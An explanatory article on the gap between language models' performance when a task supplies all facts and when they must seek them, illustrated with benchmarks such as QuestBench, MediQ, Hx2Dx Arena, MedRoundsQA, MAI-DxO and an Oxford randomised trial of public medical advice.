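# AI capabilities when information is given and when it must be sought

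## Being given the facts and having to find them

A prompt can give a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, every fact it needs to solve a problem, as an exam question does. If the prompt leaves some of those facts out, the model has to get them by asking someone, running a test or searching. Models often do much worse when they have to find facts, even on the same underlying problems, and some models' performance drops far more than others'. Many of the best-known test scores come from problems that supply all the facts, so people who use those scores to judge how well a model would work in a clinic, a software company or a laboratory are relying on a measurement of a different skill.

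An information-given setting is a test in which the model receives all the facts the task needs at the start. An information-seeking setting withholds some of those facts, so the model must obtain them by asking, testing or searching. For example, suppose someone needs a dinner menu for six people on Saturday, one guest cannot eat nuts, and the oven is broken. If the request mentions all of this, the model only has to think of dishes that fit. If the request is just "what should I cook for six people on Saturday?", the model must also find out about the nuts and the oven, which only the person asking knows about. The acquisition gap is the information-given score minus the information-seeking score on the same tasks. Some papers call it the gathering loss, the asking gap or the judgment gap.

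Everyone would read the short request the same way, so it is not ambiguous, but it has no definite answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses the term "underspecified" for such a problem. An example is a maths problem in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now.

### Four steps of seeking

The model first has to notice that something is missing. This is harder than it sounds because an underspecified request looks complete, and a model can answer it by silently filling in details, such as six guests with no dietary restrictions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote logic puzzles that lacked one, two or three deciding facts and asked models how many were missing. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the puzzles, but when two facts were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as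 too high.

But asking a model about missing facts hints that some are missing. Models did much worse in an early test without that hint. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations. The model began with a patient's age, sex and main complaint, and at each turn it could question a simulated patient or give its answer. Models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered most cases without asking anything.

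QuestBench isolates the next step, choosing what to ask. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model picks a question from a list. The best models scored above 90% on school arithmetic but only 40–50% on logic and planning problems, although a simple mechanical search ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems. To check whether the models simply couldn't do the logic, Li and colleagues kept only the problems whose complete version a model had solved. With this restriction, the choice of question improved somewhat on planning but hardly changed on logic. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and their scores are out of date, but the gap between solving a problem and seeing what it lacks has held up in later work. In the 2026 puzzles with two missing facts, no model named exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time when it had to decide for itself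 how many facts to name.

The third step is deciding when to stop. On puzzles with three missing facts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash asked one question per turn and took 2.8 turns on average before answering, by which point it had enough facts to settle the answer in 40.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 took 4.7 turns and had enough in 95.5%. Answering or starting work without the deciding facts is called premature commitment. GPT-5 usually kept asking after it had enough facts, which does little harm in a logic puzzle but more when a tired patient has to answer the questions. Outside a test, a model may also be able to hand the case to someone else. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) studies how medical models choose among these three options on the same evidence.

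Finally, the model has to use what it has learned. A model can ask the right question, learn of the nut allergy, and still suggest a frangipane tart, which is filled with ground almonds. Li and colleagues found this problem in the MediQ conversations. When they deleted the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's transcripts and rewrote the patient's answers as an ordinary paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, even though the paragraph contained no new facts about the patient. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished list of questions and answers from a game of Twenty Questions, the stronger models named the hidden object more often.

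### What a question is worth

A missing fact matters only if learning it could change what someone does. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the decision-maker learns the fact first.

Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, A with a probability of 60% or B with a probability of 40%, and each needs its own treatment. A doctor who asks nothing treats for A and is right 60% of the time. Now suppose that everyone with B has recently visited a certain region and nobody with A has. A doctor who asks whether the patient has been there is right every time, so asking the question raises accuracy by 40 percentage points.

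The doctor could instead ask how the patient has been sleeping. Suppose a third of patients give an answer that raises the probability of A to 70%, and the rest give an answer that lowers it to 55%. The doctor learns something, but A is still more likely either way, so the treatment doesn't change and the doctor is still right 60% of the time. The value of the question is therefore zero. Most real questions fall between these two cases. If 90% of patients with A have a fever and only 20% of those with B do, a doctor who treats for A when there is a fever and for B when there is none will be right in 86% of cases (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8), so asking about fever is worth 26 percentage points.

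A fact's value depends on the decision it informs. If one drug cured both diseases, even the travel question would be worth nothing. Counting a model's questions, or the facts it uncovers, is therefore a poor measure of seeking. For the same reason, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) scores a fact by regret, a worst-case relative of this value that is zero when one plan is best whether or not the fact holds. The cost of asking also matters. Huang and colleagues treat every question as equally expensive, which they say is a simplification. A biopsy costs more than a question about travel, and it is worth doing only if its value exceeds its cost.

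### A simple formula for the gap

Three numbers are enough for a rough account of the acquisition gap. Let q be the chance that the model learns the deciding fact, s its accuracy once it knows that fact, and g the guessing baseline, which is the score a model gets from the incomplete starting information alone, without asking anything. The model learns the fact in a share q of cases and then scores s. In the remaining cases it guesses and scores g. So

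seeking score = q·s + (1 − q)·g

With the fact given, the score is just s. Subtracting one from the other leaves

acquisition gap = (1 − q)·(s − g)

The gap is therefore large only when the model often misses the fact and the fact makes a real difference to its accuracy.

The formula also shows how the ranking of two models can reverse. Let g be 0.5, as on a yes-or-no question. Model A is the better reasoner, with s = 0.9, but it finds the deciding fact in only 30% of cases. Model B has s = 0.8 and finds the fact in 90%. When the test supplies the facts, A leads by 0.9 to 0.8. When the models have to find them, A scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 and B scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. This is a rank reversal, in which one model beats another when information is given but loses to it when information must be sought. To match B, A would have to find the fact in 67.5% of cases, more than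 twice as often as it does.

The results of Huang and colleagues allow a check on real models. For each puzzle, they recorded whether the facts a model had obtained were enough to determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gave; q is the share of puzzles where they were enough. They also measured s, the accuracy with all the missing facts supplied. They posed every puzzle in two versions, one where the right answer is yes and one where it is no, so g is 0.5. The table shows five of the ten models with complete figures, on puzzles with three missing facts.

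| Model | Obtained the deciding facts (q) | Accuracy with facts supplied (s) | Score by the formula | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 0.903 | 1.000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.560 | 0.852 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.275 | 0.976 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.173 | 0.808 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The formula gives a score within about 0.03 of the measured one for nine of the ten models. The exception is Qwen3-Next-80B, which did worse than a coin toss. Missing facts cannot explain that, so something else must have gone wrong in its conversations.

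The table also shows Qwen3-30B well ahead of the much smaller Qwen3-4B when the facts are supplied and well behind it when they are not. It fell behind because it obtained the facts half as often. Rankings of newer models change in the same way on medical cases. In *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna came first of seven with the full case (83.9%) and third when it had to question the patient (47.4%). In the picture-matching task in *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), one model beat Qwen3-VL-8B when it received full descriptions, lost nearly all of its lead when the descriptions were partial, and fell behind when it received none and had to ask.

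The formula treats having some of the deciding facts as having none, though two facts out of three may well improve a guess. It also assumes that asking does no harm, but in MediQ asking lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 chose the right answer in 45.6% of cases from the starting facts alone and in 42.2% when it could also ask questions. The formula cannot produce such a drop, because no value of q between 0 and 1 yields a score below g. Across the models in that study, accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% relative to answering straight away. A redesigned system, which rated its own confidence before each turn and gave reasons for the rating, gained from asking, but it closed only about half of the gap to the score with full information.

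### How a good score can hide poor asking

The guessing baseline is often surprisingly high. Huang and colleagues tested a newer model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B, on the MediQ questions without letting it ask anything. It scored between 0.58 and 0.69 on the three question sets when given partial information, and between 0.86 and 0.91 when given full information. On the hardest set, a model that never asks a question therefore gets 0.58, while a flawless interviewer with the same medical knowledge could get at most 0.86. By the formula, a model that learns the deciding facts in half of the cases would score a respectable-looking 0.72.

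The multiple-choice format accounts for part of this. In the original MediQ experiments, GPT-3.5 got 36.7% right when it was given only the question and the options, with no information about the patient. Random guessing among four options would get 25%. Common diseases probably account for more. Li and colleagues observed that models short of information tend to fall back on the most common option, and a model that does this will be right about typical patients and wrong about unusual ones.

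The puzzles show that a model can answer correctly much more often than it obtains the facts it needs. Gemini 3 Flash had the deciding facts in 40.5% of the three-fact puzzles and answered 67.5% correctly. On a set of two-way questions about whether a gene ends up switched on or off, again with three facts missing, Qwen3-4B had them in 1% of cases and was right in 53%. It was guessing between two options, though someone who saw only the 53% might conclude that it was asking moderately useful questions.

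### Matched comparisons

Measuring the gap properly requires running the same model on the same tasks in both settings, so that only the way it gets the facts differs. A model's scores on a medical exam and on a separate set of simulated consultations aren't comparable in this way, because one set may include rarer diseases, or one may be multiple-choice and the other open-ended. The question format alone can change the apparent gap a great deal. Suppose a model scores 0.86 when it has the deciding fact (s) and learns that fact half the time. If it scores 0.58 without the fact (g), the gap is 14 points. On open-ended questions where g is 0.10, the gap is 38 points, even though the model learns the fact just as often.

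A third run, with the partial information and no chance to ask, is also useful because it measures g directly. Without it, nobody could have seen that the MediQ models scored higher when they did not ask. Their scores with questions allowed would have looked low next to the full-information score, and readers would naturally have assumed that the models had asked some useful questions and missed others.

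Even in a matched comparison, not all of the gap can be attributed to the model. The information-given score is an upper limit that even a perfect seeker may be unable to reach, because the person answering may not know or the deciding test may not exist. Huang and colleagues built their puzzles so that a sufficient set of facts always exists, but they point out that sometimes no available evidence can close a real gap in knowledge. A complete case file can also contain traces of an expert's search. A reader who finds a liver biopsy in it can infer that somebody already suspected the liver, while a model starting from "I feel tired" has no such clue.

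The number of questions may also be limited. Ravenda and colleagues end each consultation after 50 questions and test requests, and requesting a test that the original doctors never ran uses up a turn and returns nothing. Tighter limits have a larger effect. Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely faults and a technician may ask three yes-or-no questions. The three answers can combine in only eight ways, so even with the best possible questions, the technician will name the right fault at most 80% of the time. Someone who is told the fault scores 100%. The remaining 20-point difference comes from the limit, and asking better questions would not reduce it.

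## Diagnosing a simulated patient

A published case report suits a matched comparison because it records what the doctors learned about a patient and their final diagnosis. Researchers can give a model the whole report, or they can make it get the facts by questioning a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who knows them. CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic, both from 2024, were early tests with simulated patients. Hx2Dx Arena, which Ravenda and colleagues published in 2026, compares the two settings in more detail.

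### One case as a file and as a conversation

Ravenda and colleagues took 1,000 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 1992 and 2026, leaving out those in which the patient could not speak for themselves. They split each report into three parts. The first is a script for the simulated patient, which covers symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family history and habits. The second is a register of every physical finding and test result, including the original scans and microscope images. The third is the final diagnosis, which only the grader receives.

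The model under test plays the doctor and starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. At each turn it can ask the patient a question, request a particular examination or test, or give its diagnosis. The patient answers briefly in everyday language and volunteers nothing, since a patient who recited half the script would give the model information it is supposed to seek. A separate agent looks up test results and never invents them. After 50 turns, the model must give a diagnosis based on the information it has.

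In the information-given version, the same model receives the opening sentence, the whole script and the whole register in a single prompt. Both versions use the same evidence and the same grader.

| Model | Full case | Own questions | Acquisition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 |
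| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 |

With 1,000 cases, chance can move each score by about three points either way, so it does not explain any of these gaps. GPT-6 Luna scored 4.2 points higher than GLM 5.3 Flash when given the full case, but 7 points lower when both had to ask for information. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored lower than GPT-6 Luna with the full case and higher when both had to ask. A hospital choosing among the three by full-case score would therefore have picked the model that did worst with the simulated patient.

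The turn limit may have contributed to this rank reversal. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, so the limit could have cut it off more often than it cut off models that finished early. Ravenda and colleagues didn't test any other limit. Even so, GLM did better within the same 50 turns.

The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how often each model found the deciding facts. The guessing baseline is presumably low, since a model would have to guess from one sentence with no list of options. If the baseline is zero, the chance of finding the deciding facts is the conversation score divided by the full-case score. A higher baseline would make that chance smaller. By this estimate, GLM found the deciding facts in at most 68% of cases, GPT-6 Luna in at most 56% and Ministral 8B in at most 39%.

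Rankings also changed on another set of cases. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,387 exam and journal cases into standardised records and tested fifteen models on them, both with the complete record and in conversation. In conversation, the model got a short note from the patient's chart and up to 20 turns with a simulated patient. All fifteen scored 13 to 39 points lower this way. Kimi-K2.5 came first both with the complete record (72.0%) and in conversation (41.9%). GPT-4o fell from second (67.5%) to fourth (31.6%), behind MiniMax-M2.5 and HuatuoGPT, which it had beaten by about seven points with the complete record. Phi-4 dropped the least, but its score with the complete record was already the lowest (33.2%), which limited how far it could fall.

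### Giving every model the same interview

A model can fail in conversation because it asks poor questions or because it reasons poorly about the answers. To separate these causes, Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the most successful interviewer, removed its diagnoses, and inserted each conversation into the other models' contexts as though those models had conducted it themselves. Each model saw GLM's questions and test requests, the replies, the images and GLM's written readings of the images, but not GLM's private reasoning, and then had to give a diagnosis.

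| Model | Own questions | GLM's interviews | Share of gap recovered | Still below full case (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4% | 56.3% | 24% | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3% | 54.1% | 15% | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5% | 52.2% | 38% | 22.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6% | 48.0% | 71% | 9.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 21.9% | 45.9% | 70% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.7% | 44.9% | 65% | 10.2 |

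The share recovered is the gain divided by the acquisition gap. Llama 4 Scout diagnosed fewer than one patient in four from its own interviews and nearly half from GLM's, a gain of 24.4 points. Its acquisition gap was 34.3 points, so it recovered 71%.

GPT-6 Luna gained 8.9 points, about a quarter of its 36.5-point gap. GLM's interviews left out some of the file, and GPT-6 Luna's full-case score shows that it could have used much of what was missing, so the rest of the gap need not be due to poor reasoning. From those interviews, it diagnosed slightly more patients than GLM itself had, though the difference is within chance. A weaker model ends up closer to its own full-case score because it could not have used the missing evidence as well.

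The formula supports this reading for the stronger models. GPT-6 Luna, GLM, DeepSeek and Gemini each scored between 67% and 72% of their full-case score when they worked from GLM's interviews. We would expect this if the interviews contained enough information to settle about two thirds of the cases, whichever model read them.

For the three weaker models, the same division gives 81% to 83%, so the interviews helped them more than the facts alone should have. GLM's readings of the images probably contributed, since a model that would misread an X-ray in the full file could use GLM's description instead. GLM's questions also contain clues to its likely diagnosis. The cases GLM solved may also be easier than average, which would raise the weaker models' scores. Some of the 71% that Llama 4 Scout recovered therefore probably comes from GLM's reasoning or from which cases GLM solved.

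Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to evidence that even the best interviewer did not obtain. That probably explains most of the gap, but not all of it comes from poor questioning. The full file still shows what the original doctors looked for, and some of its test results nearly identify the disease. Some of the models may also have seen these cases in training. They would recall a memorised case more easily from a complete file than from a one-sentence referral, which would widen the gap.

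The conversational format could also affect a model's score, because the facts arrive over dozens of turns, mixed with questions that turned up nothing useful. As the previous section described, rewriting GPT-3.5's MediQ interviews as plain paragraphs raised its accuracy. One could test for this effect by giving a model the whole file as a finished interview. If the model scored as well as it did with the ordinary file, the format would be harmless.

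### Why longer interviews did not help

GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used almost all of the 50 turns, yet their scores differ by 22 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout both stopped after about 20 to 25 turns, and their scores differ by 15 points. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than the others for most models, and shorter for none.

Difficult cases lead to longer conversations and more errors, which could hide a benefit from asking extra questions. Mohamed and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the maximum number of turns on the same cases. With more turns, a larger share of the models' questions were relevant, but diagnostic accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. Only HuatuoGPT, a model trained for medicine, gained much from longer conversations.

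Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 18 turns, and its questions uncovered 30% of the items in the patients' records. It correctly diagnosed 24.7% of patients. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 11 turns and uncovered 12% of the items, but correctly diagnosed 36.4% of patients. Most items in a medical record help little with diagnosis, but a single question can be decisive, such as asking a patient with heart failure about breathlessness when lying flat.

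Ordering tests may be different from asking questions, as GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer in Hx2Dx Arena, requested markedly more tests than any other model there. Ravenda and colleagues think that a case becomes harder when its deciding evidence lies far from the patient's complaint. They point out that the seven models averaged only 27% on lung disease, where the answer often depends on a scan, a breathing test or a question about the patient's work. The models averaged just over 51% in endocrinology (hormone disorders) and psychiatry, where the complaint leads more directly to the right questions. However, these scores come from the conversations alone, and lung cases may also be harder when models have the full file.

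### What counts as a right answer

Ravenda and colleagues counted a diagnosis as a success if it named the right kind of disease, even without the exact subtype or cause. They argue that such a partly correct answer would still send the patient to the right specialist. If only fully correct diagnoses count, the conversation scores fall to 36.6% for GLM, 32.7% for DeepSeek and 27.6% for GPT-6 Luna. The order at the top stays the same, and GLM's lead over GPT-6 Luna grows from 7 points to 9. The three weakest models fall below 8%, because most of their successes were only partly correct.

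MedRoundsQA graded answers as either right or wrong, with no partial credit for vague ones. Mohamed and colleagues manually classified the errors in 943 consultations that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong. In 40% of them, the model hedged between diseases or recommended further tests, sometimes after it had already obtained enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive, and in 13% it stopped at a broad label although the case supported a specific one. Better questions alone would therefore not fix many of these failures. Ravenda and colleagues attribute most of the loss in performance to poor questioning, but they also grade more leniently and accept some vague answers that Mohamed and colleagues would mark wrong.

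The way the patient talked also affected accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues varied the patients' education and fluency in English while keeping the medical facts fixed. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower for patients with the least education than for those with the most. One patient with heart failure got a vague stomach diagnosis after talking about eating too much salt, but got the right diagnosis after describing rapid weight gain and swelling.

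A model can reach the correct diagnosis after a poor examination. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests 31 models on 333 interactive cases and checks whether they ask the necessary questions and carry out the necessary clinical actions. Claude Opus 5 named the right disease in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4%. It scored 89.9% on the necessary questions and 44.1% on the necessary actions. On average, the 31 models named the right disease in 73.6% of cases and met every requirement in 13.4%.

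Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7% when it had to ask for the facts, so its acquisition gap on these cases can be at most 9.3 points of diagnostic accuracy. The seven models in the Hx2Dx Arena study had gaps of 25 to 37 points. The cases here are different and may be easier, but the models in that study were mostly small or cheap versions, and their gaps are probably larger than those of the strongest models.

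*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score the interview itself. In its example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness if untreated. One examiner asks about a tender scalp, pain when chewing and changes in vision, and identifies the arteritis. Another asks about stress, screen time, water and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. The second examiner's questions all fit the first idea that came to mind, and none could have shown that it was wrong.

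To detect this automatically, Chouayfati and colleagues give each symptom a code from a standard medical vocabulary and compare the symptoms an examiner asked about with those known to occur in the disease. A symptom that is always present would count ten times as much as a very rare one. A correct diagnosis earns credit only if the questions reach a minimum score, which rules out credit for lucky guesses. They do not set the minimum, because medicine has no agreed figure for how much evidence is enough.

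Chouayfati and colleagues' collection could also show whether the results from journal cases hold for ordinary patients. It covers 68,346 real emergency department patients, along with synthetic cases and 415 rare or unusual cases from published reports. It leaves out people who arrived by ambulance or in severe pain, who would be unlikely to type to a chatbot. The team has not yet run any models on it.

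### Doctors in the same position

A low score in conversation could mean only that the cases are hard to solve by asking questions. For a human baseline, Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians (qualified doctors still in specialist training) question the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases on average, in about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% in about twelve. Even the lowest-scoring physician, at 45%, did better than the best model, at 32%.

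Three physicians are a small sample, and the five models did not include Kimi-K2.5, which had the best score in the main test. The comparison also lacks a score for the physicians with the complete records, so nobody can tell how much of their lead came from asking better questions and how much from knowing more about the diseases.

Microsoft researchers had found the opposite a year earlier. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 New England Journal of Medicine cases into a similar exercise. Doctors and models started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, paying an estimated US price for each test. The 21 doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly and spent $2,963 per case. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% correctly and spent $7,850 per case.

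GPT-4o scored 20 points below the physicians in MedRoundsQA but 29 points above the doctors in Microsoft's benchmark, so the cases and rules must explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Microsoft's cases are rare and cover all of medicine, which favours a model trained on text about every specialty. Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care, where they would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred the doctors from using textbooks, colleagues or search engines, the last partly because the cases are online. MedRoundsQA draws many of its cases from medical exams, and the doctor has to rely mainly on talking to the patient.

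Microsoft's rules are also more lenient about ordering tests. When a participant requests a test that the original doctors never ran, a language model with access to the full case writes a plausible result. In Hx2Dx Arena, the same request uses up a turn and returns nothing. Nori and colleagues worried that an invented result might give away the answer, so they had physicians review 508 of the replies. The physicians flagged eight as possible problems but found none that revealed the diagnosis.

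Even with these advantages, o3's result is strong evidence against the idea that language models are always poor at seeking information. Nori and colleagues did not test o3 with the full cases, but its acquisition gap cannot exceed 21.4 points, which is less than any of the seven gaps in Hx2Dx Arena. Among the models they tested, those that spent more on tests were generally more accurate. That fits the large number of investigations GLM requested and suggests that some weaker models stop before ordering the test that would settle the diagnosis.

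Nori and colleagues then built a system, MAI-DxO, to choose tests more carefully. One language model plays all five members of a medical panel. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diseases with their probabilities, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

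In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

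Across all the cases, the panel raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and cut the cost by 40%, to $4,735. A cheaper version of the panel got 79.9% right for about $2,400. Combining the answers of several panels brought accuracy to 85.5%. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models was 11 points. Since the underlying model stayed the same, these gains came from organising its questions and reasoning differently, but the results don't show which of the two improved more.

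A version of this work that included doctors who could use reference materials appeared in the journal Science in October 2026. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), doctors got 22% of the journal cases right without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, while MAI-DxO got 83%. The ban on references therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 61-point gap between the system and the unaided doctors. On cases from American emergency departments, which are closer to everyday medicine, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

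Critics pointed out that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this difficult, and the study included neither. Сизов (2026) adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the best results used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the technology site TechCrunch. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the panel helped little in emergency cases. A stronger model may ask better questions, but it also has more medical knowledge, and a test cannot separate these effects unless it includes a version that gives the model the full case.

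None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who had none. Such false diagnoses are a real danger for a system that does well by ordering many tests. The simulation also did not establish any effect on patients' health, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft plans to study the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its recommendations for real patients with those of the doctors treating them.

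## Diagnosing with real people as the source

A simulated patient answers every question and sticks to its script, but a real person may leave out a symptom that seems unimportant or disbelieve a chatbot's correct diagnosis. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 UK adults.

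### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as one in which a young man has a severe headache after a night out. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each patient might have. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition listed for that patient.

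Participants imagined being the patient, then said what they would do and which conditions they were considering. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

Working alone with the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action and better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times as high.

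### Where the 60 points went

The 60-point drop from 94.9% to 34.5% can't all be attributed to an acquisition gap, because Bean and colleagues graded the model's answers for the first score and the participants' answers, written after talking to the model, for the second. A participant who received the right diagnosis and ignored it counted as a failure, even if the model had obtained every fact it needed.

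A third measurement helps to separate these problems. Bean and colleagues checked how often a relevant condition came up anywhere in the conversation.

| Model | Named with full scenario | Came up in conversation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |

The average for the conversations is 68.6%. About 26 of the 60 points were therefore lost before anyone mentioned a relevant condition, and about 34 afterwards, between the model's reply and the participant's answer. Only the first 26 could reflect an acquisition gap. Command R+ ranked last with the full scenario and first in conversation, but each conversation score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the reversal may not be real.

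To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine, the participant never gave the missing information. For example, one participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have helped identify the condition.

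Doctors expect patients to leave things out, so they ask about them. A model that did the same could make up for an incomplete first message, so the acquisition gap includes both the omission and the failure to ask. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency because the messages were so similar. If GPT-4o had asked how the headache began, it would have known about the sudden onset in both conversations.

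The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how much missing facts could explain. At most 21 of the 30 participants gave the model enough information, so q is at most 0.7. With s at 0.949, the models would name a relevant condition in up to 66% of conversations, not counting lucky guesses. The measured figure was 69%, so missing facts could account for nearly all of the 26-point drop. However, 30 transcripts are a small sample, and the models probably guessed right in some conversations without enough facts, so other mistakes could also explain part of the drop.

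The transcripts also contain failures to use information, which better questions would not have prevented. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two more, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia".

The larger loss came after the models made their suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

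The drop was much smaller for the course of action, at about 12 points, but accuracy there also had less room to fall. Even with the full scenario, the models chose correctly in only 56% of cases, and picking one of the five options at random would be right 20% of the time. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that participants passed on the relevant facts more reliably.

### Simulated patients compared with real ones

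Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants, ten times for each model and scenario. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

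The simulated participants scored higher than real people, and their scores were mostly a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. When choosing the course of action in a scenario was ten points harder for simulated participants, it was only two to three points harder for real ones. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores showed no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on only ten scenarios. Exam questions were also a poor guide, as models scored above 80% on questions about some conditions for which their users scored below 20%.

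The simulated participants' higher scores are a reason for caution about benchmarks such as Hx2Dx Arena, but the finding doesn't apply to them directly. In those benchmarks, the model under test gives the diagnosis itself, whereas the simulated participants in the Oxford study, like the real ones, had to pick an answer from the model's suggestions. They may have scored higher because they described symptoms more fully or because they used the advice better. Only the first would distort a benchmark in which the patient just answers questions.

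### Old models, acted symptoms and tidy scenarios

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, said that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports her claim for the models it tested, but doesn't show whether it holds for later ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it's unclear whether people using them would do any better.

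The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's illness. They were not in pain or afraid, and they could not answer questions that the scenario didn't cover. Real patients know more about their symptoms and have more reason to describe them carefully. But they have to notice their symptoms and find words for them, while the participants could read theirs off a page. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

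The 94.9% score is probably higher than a good interviewer could achieve with the same people, because the doctors who wrote the scenarios had already chosen the symptoms and described them clearly. That is much of what a doctor does when taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the work that such tests skip. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The Oxford scenarios did include some irrelevant details, so the models still had some sorting to do.

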